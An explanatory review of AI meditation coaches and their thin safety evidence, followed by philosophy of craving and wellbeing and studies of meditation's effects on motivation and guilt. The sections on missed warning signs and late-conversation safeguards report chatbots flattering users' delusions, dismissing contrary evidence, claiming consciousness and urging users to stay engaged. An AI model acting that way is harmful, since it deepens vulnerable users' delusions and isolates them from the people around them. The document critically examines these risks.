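The third part rewrites a script template for the user based on their mood, the technique they prefer, the conversation they have just had, and a summary of the three most relevant earlier sessions. A synthetic voice then reads the script aloud.

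Suppose the accountant opens the app on the evening after she misses the promotion. She selects a low mood, the goal "Challenging Situations" and a length of ten minutes, and in the conversation she mentions the meeting and her tight chest. The script might then guide her through the course's main technique, which here would mean labeling her mental picture of herself at the head of the table as "see", her inner commentary as "hear" and the tightness as "feel".

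Unified Mindfulness also trains equanimity, which it defines as letting experiences come and go "without push and pull", so MindfulAgents teaches a form of detachment. But users can also choose goals such as "Peak Performance" and "Find Your Purpose", and the researchers trained the models to match the experts' scripts, not to weaken anyone's desires.

The experts approved the templates, but only automatic checks review the rewritten script before it reaches the user. A psychologist advising the researchers warned that the system shouldn't try to "fix" panic attacks and needed a way to hand users over to a human or a crisis service. In response, the researchers added standard replies for emergencies and prompts that look for warning signs. However, the menu of goals still includes "Panic Attack", and none of the outcomes they list measures how often the checks detect a user in distress.

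The researchers generated scripts for 12 invented users to decide what information the third part should receive. Two experts rated the scripts from 1 to 10 without knowing which version of the system had written them. Scripts from an untrained GPT model averaged 5.72, and those from the trained model averaged 7.76. Ratings rose further when the model also received a reminder of the chosen technique, and again when it received material from the conversation. The experts judged how closely each script followed the course, how personal it was and how good it was overall, but gave no separate rating for safety.

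### Two tests of MindfulAgents

In a lab study, 13 people tried three versions of a meditation system for about ten minutes each. One played fixed scripts, another personalised the scripts from menu choices, and the full system added conversation. Participants rated the full system above the fixed scripts for deepening self-awareness and reducing stress. Seven liked the full system best overall and five preferred the menu-based version, but the ratings of these two didn't differ significantly.

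The stress result is weak evidence because participants filled in the questionnaire only after trying all three versions. Their answers show which version they thought had relaxed them. Measuring stress before and after each version would have given stronger evidence.

The four-week study had more participants and measured more things. All 62 participants first took the same two-week course. For the next two weeks they practised as much as they liked, 29 with MindfulAgents and 33 with fixed scripts. The table compares the two groups over those last two weeks. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions worked equally well.

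| Outcome | MindfulAgents compared with fixed scripts |
|---|---|
| Sessions per day | Higher: 0.94 against 0.40 (p = 0.002) |
| Mindfulness questionnaire | Larger improvement (p = 0.023) |
| Mood | No significant difference (p = 0.917) |
| Anxiety | No significant difference (p = 0.587) |
| Sleep quality | No significant difference (p = 0.594) |
| Adverse experiences | Not among the listed measures |

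People practised more with MindfulAgents, the personalised system, but how much more is uncertain. The MindfulAgents group completed 425 sessions, or 14.7 per person, while the other group completed 279, or 8.5 per person. The ratio between these per-person figures is smaller than the ratio between the daily averages.

Wu and colleagues count improved mood in the MindfulAgents group among the system's benefits, but the comparison with fixed scripts gives no reason to credit personalisation for it. The gain in mindfulness is better evidence that personalisation helps, although people may also rate themselves as more mindful on a questionnaire after two weeks with an attentive coach.

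The study provides very little evidence about safety. The researchers measured anxiety, but a group's average can stay flat while one or two people get much worse. The complaints they describe from interviews at the end are about delays, a robotic voice, a long set-up and forced references to the same personal event, so distress probably wasn't common. But even if they had asked all 29 users of MindfulAgents about adverse experiences and nobody had reported one, the true rate could still have been as high as about 10%, roughly the rate of distressing experiences among the adults who used the Healthy Minds Program.

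The participants were also unusually likely to cope well. About 84% had meditated before. The researchers excluded 24 of the original 91 people for completing fewer than 11 of the 14 introductory lessons, so anyone who gave up early because meditation upset them never reached the AI coach. Two members of the team have email addresses at Equa Health, the company whose app supplied the lesson scripts. This connection is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes an independent test more valuable.

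### Other systems

*Large Language Model Agents for Improving Engagement with Behavior Change Interventions* (Kumar, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots that accompany meditation videos. In the first experiment, 502 online workers each took part in one session. One chatbot explained mindfulness, and another helped people reflect on the exercise and plan the next one. People who used either chatbot with the video said they were more likely to practise than people who used neither. Chatbot users also complained about repetition and wanted more small talk.

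Intentions are a poor guide to behaviour, so the researchers then followed 54 people for three weeks. They gave the explaining chatbot a friendly persona called Mindy and offered it to half of them. Those participants started 18% more of the daily exercises and finished 12% more. The reflection chatbot made no significant difference to how much people practised.

That result is some evidence against the idea that talking through one's feelings with an AI helps people keep meditating. In the lab study of MindfulAgents, too, adding a conversation to menu-based personalisation brought no clear advantage. Friendliness and variety may matter more. Some users of MindfulAgents said they came back to see what was different, and one user of the fixed scripts called them "boring and annoying". Kumar and colleagues set out to study intentions, practice and wellbeing measures such as stress, and their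 research questions did not include adverse experiences.

Personalising meditation sessions with AI doesn't always improve them. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier system by Nguyen and colleagues, who trained the open model LLaMA-2 to write sessions from details about each participant. People rated these sessions no better than sessions made without AI, largely because the model often made things up.

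The virtual-reality system in *Generative Multi-Sensory Meditation* generates scenery and music as well as words. Thirty people completed the study, all native Chinese without any reported psychiatric disorder, and another four withdrew partway through. The researchers measured mood, immersion, user experience and brain activity, and compared brain activity during each generated meditation with activity while sitting quietly with eyes closed. More activity during a virtual-reality meditation than during quiet sitting doesn't show whether AI-generated meditation is better than a recording or whether it is safe.

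There is less evidence on commercial products, even though far more people use them. Headspace's figures on Ebb show how many people return and how many conversations get a thumbs-up, but a thumbs-up doesn't measure later effects, such as how someone slept that night. Insight Timer's *ai safety* says that Reflect, an AI feature in the company's meditation app, asks questions and offers reflections but gives no advice or therapy, and that customisation makes it feel more like "a trusted companion". Bharath's reporting on religious chatbots such as GitaGPT covers what they offer and how some users feel about them, but it can't show how often they do harm.

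According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, many trials of AI for mental health also don't systematically track harms, and rely on what users report about their satisfaction or symptoms.

### Missing the signs

Without direct evidence, the best available approach is to consider how an AI coach might make a bad experience worse and look for the closest thing researchers have observed.

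The simplest failure is to miss that a user is in serious trouble. A coach that works through text and menus depends on what users tell it, and they may not realise that they are in trouble. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm linked to general chatbots, 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand. Loss of insight (not recognising that something is wrong) features in 60.0% of the second-hand reports but only 22.1% of the first-hand ones.

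The second-hand cases may have been more severe, since someone who has lost insight is unlikely to report themselves. This is a problem for an AI coach because it would receive only the user's own account.

This evidence comes from chatbots in general. Meditation may add to the difficulty, since dissociation can feel like a relief. If the accountant has gone numb and truthfully selects a good mood, MindfulAgents will write a session suited to someone who is fine.

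### Calling distress progress

The evidence on this failure comes from meditation taught by humans. In *Progress or Pathology?*, Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues (2020) analysed interviews with 32 meditation teachers and clinicians and with 60 Western Buddhists who had run into difficulties with meditation. These 60 are the same people whose difficulties are listed in the 2017 catalogue. One interviewee said that they view nearly everything that comes up on a retreat as part of the retreat, and describe the whole practice as a purification of the mind. On that view, almost any distress can count as a sign that the practice is working.

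Another interviewee was more careful. Meditation will unsettle people, and it helps to tell them that this doesn't mean anything is wrong. But it can be hard to tell whether an agitated student will settle or get worse, and this interviewee didn't want to normalise the agitation "if the wheels are starting to fall off".

A language model could easily learn to reassure people without also learning to be cautious. MindfulAgents learned to converse from recorded lessons. It uses a person's mood to adjust what Wu and colleagues call the "normalization language" of a script, the part that tells the person their feelings are normal. That reassurance is kind and accurate for someone who is annoyed that their mind keeps wandering, but it would be bad for someone who hasn't slept for three nights. Nobody has reported MindfulAgents making this mistake, but the published tests weren't designed to find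 it.

### Prescribing more practice

Developers of AI coaches have a legitimate reason to encourage practice. Wu and colleagues cite a study estimating that people need about 160 hours of lifetime practice for a clinically significant improvement in distress, and about 270 hours for the gains to stabilise. Someone who practised for ten minutes at a time, as often as the MindfulAgents group did on average, would take nearly three years to reach 160 hours, so by that estimate a user who wants to stop after two weeks has done only a small fraction of the practice needed.

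The same advice could be dangerous for someone whom meditation is harming. *A place to land*, an interview in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle about meditators in crisis, describes people whose symptoms worsen when they practise more and ease when they practise less. Many had sharply increased their practice, often on a retreat. The interview describes people who sought help, so it can't show how common this is, but it is consistent with Britton and colleagues' finding that people who practised more had more adverse experiences.

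The evidence on dose comes from meditation research, while studies of AI meditation systems show that AI can raise the dose. This evidence includes no observation of an AI coach raising it for someone who was already struggling. Mindy and MindfulAgents both increased practice on average, but neither study's published results separate users who were doing well from users who weren't.

### Agreeing that the user has awakened

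If the accountant felt a sudden, enormous calm after a week of long sessions and told her coach that she was enlightened, a sycophantic coach would congratulate her. Language models become sycophantic partly because people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers train on those ratings.

Almost all the evidence on AI systems that guide meditation comes from general chatbots. Of the reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 55.1% involve delusions and 32.4% involve grandiose beliefs. Fifty-nine reports describe a chatbot validating the person's beliefs, and three describe a chatbot challenging them. The true ratio must be less lopsided than twenty to one, because at least 123 of the reports describe neither, and a person whom a chatbot had talked out of a delusion would have had no harm to report.

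*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes 17 possible cases of "AI psychosis" reported in the media. They fall into three groups: spiritual or messianic beliefs, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic or dependent attachment to an AI. No clinician had validated these cases, and many of the people already had mental health conditions.

Chat logs are better evidence because they record what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who began by discussing mental health and personal problems and came to believe that the chatbot was omniscient and sacred. Another user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted the idea that it was sentient. The chatbot dismissed this material and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger.

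*Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests models with simulated users, one of whom talks about their troubles to a chatbot and gradually starts to treat it as a spiritual authority. This is uncomfortably close to a coaching session, where the chatbot is also a patient listener that is always available. In the mild version, the user wonders whether a cousin's illness is a test, asks whether some people are chosen for a purpose, and takes the chatbot's replies as a sign. None of this is plainly delusional. Many religious people in good health ask similar questions, so a coach that treated every such question as a psychiatric emergency would be wrong and insulting.

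Models differ in how they respond to users' delusions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), human raters read conversations with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. One rater found that a GPT-4o conversation was full of reinforcement for the delusion and had no protective elements. Some remarks about GPT-5 were more favorable. In one set of conversations, it consistently challenged the user's false claims, but it often opened with a short statement that seemed to validate them. In another case, it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. These remarks concern particular conversations with models that are now old, so they can't show how often a coach built today would fail.

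### Safeguards late in a conversation

Some of these failures take time to develop. One rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious only "at a certain point" in the conversation, and then urged the user to stay with it. Many cases in *The Psychogenic Machine* also began with harmless use and deteriorated gradually. A model that responds well to a worrying first message may therefore respond badly to the fiftieth, which a test of single questions wouldn't reveal.

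MindfulAgents has some protection against this. Each session starts from an approved template and ends within about 15 minutes, so a script has little time to drift. The weak point is its memory. Suppose the accountant says in the opening conversation that she no longer feels real, and the system stores this as an insight into the nature of the self. The next day, it writes a session that builds on this supposed insight, then stores her response to that session too. Within a week, the mistake could shape every script, even though the experts approved every template. The design makes this possible, but no study has observed it.

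Long relationships with a chatbot may also attract the people who are most at risk. The Collective Intelligence Project's survey report *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* found that people prone to delusional thinking were more likely to use AI to validate beliefs that the people around them had dismissed. The moderate correlation (0.37) doesn't show that AI made anyone's beliefs worse, but an AI coach will probably have some of these users.

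### Standing in for a teacher or a clinician

The simulated believer in *Lost in Delusion* gradually puts the chatbot ahead of other people, at one point telling it that "my therapist doesn't get it". The researchers wrote that behaviour into the role, so it isn't a finding about real people. In the chat logs, though, a real chatbot dismissed evidence that a user had gathered from people they knew.

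AI meditation systems encourage closeness for reasons unrelated to delusion. Participants in the four-week study described MindfulAgents as a companion. Wu and colleagues welcome this, and suggest that future versions could detect stress from physiological signals and offer support before the user asks. Insight Timer describes Reflect in similar language but denies that it offers therapy. Users who are fond of their companion may give little thought to the distinction between companionship and therapy.

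According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, many wellness chatbots avoid being classified as medical devices even when people use them for something close to clinical care, and their makers' duty of care is often unclear.

Beloborodova and colleagues suggest that social support could reduce the risk of adverse experiences. They cite a theory that the human brain evolved to assume that other people are around, and regulates emotion and responses to threat accordingly. An AI coach might therefore make lonely users safer than a recording does, if the brain treats a chatbot as company. It might make them less safe if the brain doesn't and they confide in the chatbot instead of in their friends. The meditation studies so far can't show which of these is right.

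### How human teachers judge the same problems

An AI coach deciding whether the accountant's calm was progress or a warning sign would face a question that meditation teachers have debated for centuries. The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, an eighth-century Buddhist text, lists 50 deceptive states that can arise in a concentrated mind. In one, the meditator believes he has achieved full realisation and looks down even on the Buddhas. In another, he is full of dread and wants to die. According to the text, this second state is harmless if he knows its cause and ruinous if he mistakes it for a saintly one, as a coach would if it congratulated him.

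Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *I was trying to save the world*, studied delusion-like beliefs by interviewing more than 100 meditators, teachers and clinicians in the West. They found that Buddhist communities treat some unusual beliefs as normal in the right circumstances. For example, a tradition might accept communication with a teacher who has no body, which would alarm many Western psychiatrists. Some of the experts interviewed still called delusion-like beliefs a "red flag" that requires close monitoring or immediate help.

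In practice, teachers often leave aside the question of whether an experience is religious or pathological, and ask whether the student needs more support. Lindahl and colleagues identified 11 criteria that teachers and meditators use:

- *The experience:* what it is like, how distressing it is, how long it lasts, and whether the person can control it.
- *The person:* their health history, whether they can still function, whether they can question their own interpretation, and how the experience affects them in the long run.
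- *The setting:* the circumstances in which it began, whether it fits the person's culture or tradition, and whether the teacher has the skills and resources to deal with it.

Control is a good example of how these criteria work. One lifelong meditator had always come back from many strange experiences, but said of the latest, "I can't get out of this". The American psychiatric manual makes a similar distinction. It doesn't count depersonalisation that people deliberately bring about in meditation as a disorder, but notes that some of them lose control of it over time.

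A text-based coach could ask about most of these things, including how long the accountant's calm has lasted, whether she can turn it off, whether she is still going to work, and whether she has ever had a manic episode. One teacher similarly described asking students who seemed out of touch with reality to explain a little more, to tell an odd belief from the start of serious trouble.

Judging the answers is harder because an AI coach may have only the student's word, whereas a teacher on a retreat can see that a student has stopped eating or is trembling. The last criterion may be the hardest for an AI system, since it requires a teacher to recognise that a problem is beyond them.

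Human teachers are also an inconsistent standard for judging AI coaches. Lindahl and colleagues describe the criteria people say they use, which isn't evidence that they apply them correctly. Most of the meditators in those interviews had a teacher when their difficulties began. The review *Mindfulness-Based Interventions to Implement the Psychological Well-Being of Nursing Students* notes that a programme's safety seems to depend partly on the trainer's experience and professionalism, and that trainers' expertise varies widely. An AI coach could be worse than a good teacher and still better than some people who now teach meditation.

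### The case for an AI coach

Supporters of AI coaches can point out that most app users have no teacher. Wu and colleagues argue that a personal teacher would be too expensive for most programmes to provide. The realistic alternative to an AI coach is therefore often a recording, which repeats the instruction to return to the breath even when the listener is panicking.

An AI coach could at least ask users about bad experiences. MindfulAgents already requests feedback after every session, and its makers could add specific questions about sleep, fear and feeling unreal. Specific questions matter because Britton and colleagues found that a single open-ended question missed most bad experiences. Some people might also be franker with software than with a teacher they hope to impress, as the family in Chennai seem to have been with ChatGPT.

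An AI coach could also adjust how much a user meditates. Meditation programmes for people with psychosis typically limit practice to about ten minutes and don't require any at home, according to Solomonova and colleagues. A coach could set similar limits for a user who reported early signs of trouble, or end the practice altogether. It could also compare a user's answers over months, and might notice that they had started writing much longer messages in the middle of the night.

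These are reasonable hopes for what a coach could do, but MindfulAgents collects feedback mainly to personalise later sessions. Existing trials show that AI coaches can increase practice, but not that they can identify when to reduce it.

A trial could compare an AI coach with recordings and ask both groups the same questions about adverse experiences, but it would have to be large. If 3% of people using recordings reported functional impairment, as in the adult Healthy Minds sample, researchers would need about 750 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate with the AI coach. The four-week study of MindfulAgents had 62 people in total.

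## Is wanting less good for a person?

Craving less probably makes most people's lives feel better, but giving up a goal can leave a person worse off even if she feels better. Philosophers who think craving is what makes an experience bad needn't conclude that people should drop their goals. In experiments, a single short meditation has made people slightly less keen on dull tasks and less inclined to make amends to someone they had wronged. Researchers know much less about what months of practice do to people's goals.

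### The Buddhist case against craving

The Buddha taught that suffering comes from *taṇhā*, Pali for "thirst" or "craving". *Better to Be a Renunciant* (Fink, 2013) explains why satisfying cravings doesn't bring lasting happiness. Suppose the accountant finally becomes a manager. She will soon get used to the job and start craving something else. She can't keep the job forever, so she also has something new to fear losing. And until she gets the promotion, she has to worry about other people's decisions.

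Fink goes further and argues that a craving does a person no good even when she satisfies it. If she doesn't get what she craves, she would have been better off without the craving. If she does get it, she only removes a discomfort that the craving created, as a cigarette relieves a smoker's need for one.

One objection is that food tastes better to someone who is hungry. Fink replies that people can enjoy food without craving it, and that the relief of eating is no more pleasant than the hunger was unpleasant. If relief justified the discomfort before it, he argues, it would make sense to hit your hand with a hammer to enjoy the pain subsiding. But the pain of a hammer blow outweighs the relief by an unusually large margin. An hour of mild hunger before an excellent dinner may well be worth it, so Fink hasn't shown that every craving leaves a person worse off overall. It is easier to believe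 that most cravings do, and that would be reason enough to help people with them.

Fink argues that someone waiting for medical test results would be much better off if she were indifferent to them, because relief at good news doesn't make up for days of anxiety. This is persuasive about the anxiety, but if she had no preference for being healthy, she would have had no reason to take the tests. Fink partly allows for this when he says that in another sense nobody is ever free from desire, since desires motivate all our actions, and that people can act without being attached to their goals.

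Buddhist texts have another word, *chanda*, for the wish to do something. *Chanda* can be unwholesome, as in sensual desire, a traditional hindrance to meditation. But the path also depends on wholesome *chanda*, such as the aspiration to become kinder or to train the mind. In the *Unnabha Sutta*, an early Buddhist discourse, a man objects that nobody could use desire to get rid of desire, because the process would never end. In reply to questions from the monk Ānanda, the man agrees that he had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and that this desire subsided once he arrived. Ānanda says the desire for liberation subsides in the same way once a person reaches it.

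The Buddhist case therefore supports helping the accountant with her tight chest without weakening her wish to do good work. It doesn't necessarily support preserving her wish for the promotion. A Buddhist teacher might ask whether she wants the promotion to be useful to her team or to gain status.

### Epicurus and the limit of pleasure

The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought pleasure was the goal of life, but he also recommended wanting little. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023) describes the two kinds of pleasure in Epicurus's philosophy. Kinetic pleasure is the active removal of a pain, as when a thirsty person drinks. Static pleasure is the contentment of having no pain left to remove. Epicurus thought no pleasure was greater than this, so once bread has ended someone's hunger, a banquet wouldn't make her any happier.

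Epicurus also sorted desires by whether they are worth having. Some are natural and necessary, such as the desire for food or shelter. Others are natural but unnecessary, such as the desire for expensive food. Desires for fame or unlimited wealth are empty, because no amount is ever enough. He advised people to satisfy the necessary desires, which is usually easy, and to get rid of the empty ones.

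For Epicurus, whether wanting less is good depends on what a person wants. He would probably tell an accountant who wants to be a manager for the status to give up that desire, but he would not say the same to someone who wants a wage that covers her rent. A coach that weakened both desires equally would follow his advice in the first case but not in the second.

Many people would still deny that all pleasure is relief. Someone who hears a beautiful song by accident doesn't seem to have been suffering from its absence. An Epicurean can answer that she was slightly bored or restless without noticing, but it is hard to see how anyone could check.

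### Is a contented moment already perfect?

Gloor develops these Buddhist and Epicurean ideas into a view he calls *tranquilism*. He holds that a moment with no craving for change is already as good as it can be, so more pleasure can't improve it.

Gloor defends this with a thought experiment. Suppose you are lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning and learn that you could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life. You would have to walk through the cold for a minute first, and you would forget the whole experience by morning. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed. If more pleasure always made a life better, staying would be a mistake.

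Many people would share his intuition, but the forgetting probably explains part of it. Someone might turn down a pleasure she won't remember and still get up for one she will. Gloor would reply that a treasured memory matters because of its place in her life and goals, which tranquilism isn't meant to evaluate.

Another objection is that wanting something can feel good. A person may enjoy planning a holiday, for example. Gloor answers that she isn't craving anything, because she doesn't need her present experience to be different. This answer is plausible, and it is another reason to distrust ratings of desire. The accountant might rate her desire for the promotion at nine out of ten because she is miserable without it, or because she is excited about applying.

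### Satisfied desires and desires one never had

The philosopher Christoph Fehige defends a related view, *antifrustrationism*, which concerns preferences whether or not people feel them. He set it out in a paper in *Preferences*, a collection edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998). On this view, a frustrated preference is bad for a person, but having a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference. In a passage that Ajantaival quotes, Fehige writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

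His best-known example involves a woman called Kate. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. She now has one more satisfied preference, but it seems absurd to say we have done her a favour.

The *desire-satisfaction theory* of wellbeing gives a different answer. On its simplest version, a person's wellbeing depends on how far her desires are satisfied (Heathwood, 2019, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*). The table compares the three views on the accountant's promotion, assuming nothing else in her life differs.

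| The accountant's situation | Tranquilism (her experience only) | Antifrustrationism | Desire-satisfaction theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the promotion calmly and gets it | As good as possible | As good as possible | Good |
| Never wanted the promotion | As good as possible | As good as possible | Neither good nor bad |
| Wants it calmly and doesn't get it | As good as possible | Bad | Bad |
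| Craves it and doesn't get it | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The best argument for the desire-satisfaction theory is that people want things to happen, not just to feel a certain way. The accountant wants to run a team. If a coach made her forget that desire, she would feel better, but she wouldn't have got anything she wanted. Gloor accepts part of this, writing that people want the world actually to go well by their goals, not merely to believe that it is.

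The theory has trouble with cases like Kate's. Heathwood discusses one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. Every morning she has a very strong desire for another dose, which she can always satisfy at once, and neither the desire nor the dose feels good or bad. Her life contains thousands of extra satisfied desires, yet it doesn't seem any better.

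Heathwood's solution is to count only what genuinely attracts a person, not what she is merely disposed to pursue. The addict reaches for the syringe every morning, but nothing about the injection appeals to her. This would also explain why a smoker can have a terrible month while quitting, even though quitting is what he most wants. He is attracted to cigarettes and has only resolved not to smoke them. A coach that eased his cravings would improve his month according to both this theory and tranquilism.

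Supporters of the desire-satisfaction theory also disagree about whether it is good to replace desires that are hard to satisfy with easier ones. John Rawls objected that anyone who accepted such a theory would have to be ready to abandon her loyalties whenever new aims promised more satisfaction. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) discusses a distinction by Brian Barry that offers a way to avoid this implication. One can favour satisfying people's existing desires while being neutral about creating new desires and satisfying those.

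If satisfied desires are simply good to have, the accountant might gain by replacing her ambition with a fondness for tea, short walks and early nights. On Barry's alternative, the new desires don't make up for the old one, because she wanted the promotion.

If a coach weakened a person's ambition without her agreement, this would probably frustrate her preference for choosing her own aims, even if she didn't know about it. Under antifrustrationism, that frustration counts against removing the ambition, even though a preference that no longer exists can't itself be frustrated.

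### An underpaid worker learns to be content

Suppose a care worker earns £12 an hour and learns that a colleague earns £14 for the same job. At 40 hours a week, the difference is £4,160 a year. She lies awake feeling angry and asks an AI coach for help. Six weeks later she sleeps well and no longer wants a raise.

She might have acquired an *adaptive preference*, meaning that she wants less because she believes she can't get more. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compares such people to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable, so their desires change without their noticing. Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend.

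Elster's distinction depends on how the care worker came to be content. She may have weighed a long dispute with her employer against quiet evenings with her children, chosen the evenings, and asked the coach to help her stop dwelling on money. That is character planning, and it is hard to object to. Or she may have assumed that her manager would refuse a raise, spent six weeks following prompts to appreciate what she had, and then noticed that a raise no longer seemed worth having, without ever deciding to give it up.

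If an AI coach's makers rewarded it for weakening desires, then someone other than the care worker planned the change in her, a possibility the fox didn't face.

One rough check would be to tell her that three colleagues have just asked for £14 and got it. If she immediately wants the same, she was probably content before because she believed asking was pointless. If she still doesn't want it, the check is less informative, because she may have made a considered choice or may have permanently lost the desire without choosing to.

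Martha Nussbaum worries more about what people learn to accept. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. The kiln paid men more for lighter work and promoted only men. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they are doing, and that we should ask what they are able to do and be.

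Elster's and Nussbaum's standards can lead to different judgments about the care worker. If a raise really is impossible and she deliberately trains herself not to mind, she has shaped her desires freely by Elster's standard. By Nussbaum's, she still lacks a real opportunity to earn fair pay, however wisely she has responded. Both judgments can be true because Elster's is about her and Nussbaum's is about her circumstances.

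The case for detachment is strongest when a worker can't get a raise, because anger would keep her awake at night without improving her pay. It would also be condescending to assume that every worker who accepts low pay has adapted to it, since some have correctly judged that complaining would get them fired.

But a coach usually can't know whether a raise is impossible, and an employer who provides the coach may prefer that employees not find out. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Mindfulness meditation reduces motivation*, a meditation instructor at a large US company says that chief executives like mindfulness because it makes employees responsible for reducing their own stress, though this is one person's impression. Kelly's *Mindful, mindless or misunderstood* describes a broader critique by Ronald Purser, who argues that mindfulness as now taught accepts the demands of the market. Purser wants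 courses to look beyond managing one's own mind, but he doesn't want people to abandon the practice.

A philosopher could accept much of the case against craving and still side with the care worker. Ajantaival describes views on which the only good is the absence of bad things, but these can include being exploited or manipulated. On such a view, her situation could be bad even if it never bothered her again.

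Heathwood's theory is less help because he is inclined to count people's actual desires, including those they didn't form autonomously. He therefore can't dismiss her new contentment just because of how it arose, but he could still say that her life would contain more satisfaction with an extra £80 a week.

### Is contentment no better than dreamless sleep?

Tranquilism holds that only the absence of craving makes a moment good. The hardest objection to it is that a sleeping person has no cravings, which implies that an evening of laughing with friends is no better than two hours of dreamless sleep. On this view, the evening is worse than sleep if the person spends even a minute of it wishing for more comfortable shoes.

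Gloor accepts that unconsciousness ranks with the best experiences. He follows Epicurus in arguing that nothing can be a problem for someone who isn't there to experience it. If experience is all that matters, this seems to have the alarming consequence that a painless death would be good for a happy person, because it would spare her every future craving.

He replies that other things can matter besides experience. Tranquilism evaluates experiences, but a complete moral view can also give weight to people's goals, including their wish to go on living. He gives a similar answer about life's greatest moments, such as holding one's newborn child for the first time. Much of their importance comes from their place in a person's life. If someone faked the memories that led up to such a moment, it might feel just as intense but would lose much of its appeal.

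Gloor's reply avoids the conclusion about death, but it makes tranquilism a much weaker argument for wanting less. If goals matter, reducing them can be a loss, and a measure of craving wouldn't record it. The reply also depends on a person's goals to protect her, so a system that weakened all of them, including her wish to live, would weaken that protection.

Some people will also find the reply incomplete because they think the laughter itself is better than sleep, whatever it contributes to anyone's goals. Gloor thinks people's introspection may reasonably differ on this.

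On most of these views, a coach would be good for the care worker if it helped her sleep and left her determined to ask for £14. Experiments are needed to find out whether calming a person down weakens her determination.

### Motivation after one session

*Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance* (Hafenbrack and Vohs, 2018) reports five experiments. The researchers randomly assigned people to a recorded meditation of 8 to 15 minutes or another activity, usually a recording that told them to let their minds wander. In four experiments, the researchers then described a task and asked people how motivated they were to do it and how long they would be willing to spend on it.

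The table shows the effect of meditation on motivation in standard deviations, so a negative number means that meditators were less motivated.

| Participants | Task | Motivation | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 US online workers | Solving anagrams | −0.46 | Not measured |
| 148 employed people in France | Editing a student's cover letters | −0.34 | No significant difference |
| 199 US online workers | Solving anagrams | −0.39 | Meditators did better (3.13 solved against 2.39) |
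| 90 US online workers | Copying out a privacy policy | −0.47 | No significant difference |
| 99 US online workers | Thinking of uses for a brick | Not measured | No significant difference |

Hafenbrack and Vohs also pooled their published and unpublished experiments, which makes it less likely that they reported only the ones that worked. Across six experiments with 745 people, meditation lowered motivation by 0.28 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.43). If scores follow a bell curve, the average meditator was less motivated than about 61% of the comparison group. Across 14 experiments with 1,588 people, meditation did not significantly affect performance.

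The researchers propose that meditation makes people think less about the future, which leaves them less energised and so less motivated. The evidence for this sequence is fairly weak. Participants rated their motivation before they answered the questions about the future and their energy, and when the researchers tested both explanations together, only energy made a significant difference.

Performance may have held up because meditators were less distracted. In the brick experiment, they said the recording had given them more of a break from their worries, and people who got more of a break reported concentrating better. The researchers also told participants to do the tasks. At home, people can put off things they don't feel like doing, so a loss of motivation might matter more.

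The tasks were also dull and had little to do with people's lives. Hafenbrack and Vohs suggest that meditation may have helped people notice how little the tasks mattered to them, and that it could increase motivation for work they care about. If so, meditation might make the accountant less keen to file her expenses but no less ambitious.

Carleton University's *Mindfully motivated* describes research by Aidan Smyth and Marina Milyavskaya in which ten minutes of meditation may have sustained or increased people's motivation for their own goals, but not for a laboratory task. Smyth and Milyavskaya call the evidence preliminary.

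Oberleiter, Wainig and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 91 people to a recorded meditation or a control condition and asked them about a personal goal before and after (*No Effects of a Brief Mindfulness Intervention on Controlled Motivation and Amotivation*). They found that meditation had no effect on how much people pursued the goal because of outside pressure, or on how much they lacked motivation for it. A trial of that size could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hafenbrack and Vohs found.

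*A meta-analysis of the association between mindfulness and motivation* combines 34 studies and reports that mindfulness training slightly increased motivation. But 27 of the studies were correlational, so only a few provide evidence that training causes the increase.

So far, there is decent evidence that a short meditation briefly reduces enthusiasm for tedious tasks, but no good evidence that it weakens personal goals. Hafenbrack and Vohs say it is an open question whether regular meditators show the same drop in motivation. Regular practice might repeat the effect every day, or it might leave people healthier and more energetic.

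### Guilt and making amends

Guilt is unpleasant but can be useful. Suppose the accountant snaps at a junior colleague after missing her promotion. Her guilt hurts, but it may also make her apologise. If she meditates until the guilt fades, she may feel better without ever apologising.

*Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Andrew Hafenbrack, Matthew LaPalme and Isabelle Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 people. In the first, people wrote about either something that made them feel guilty or the previous day. They then listened to a breathing meditation or to a recording that let their minds wander. Those who meditated felt less guilty, whichever topic they had written about.

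*Got Guilt?*, from the Foster School of Business, describes another of the experiments, in which people wrote about someone they had wronged and some then meditated. The researchers asked everyone to divide an imaginary $100 between a birthday gift for that person, a charity for flood victims in Africa, and themselves. The meditators put 17% less money toward the gift than the others did. For example, if the others gave $40, the meditators would have given about $33.

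In the last experiment, people who did a loving-kindness meditation, which involves wishing others well, had stronger intentions to apologise and make up than people who did a breathing meditation. The researchers link this to feelings of love and greater attention to other people. This comparison doesn't show that loving-kindness meditation makes people more likely to apologise than not meditating would.

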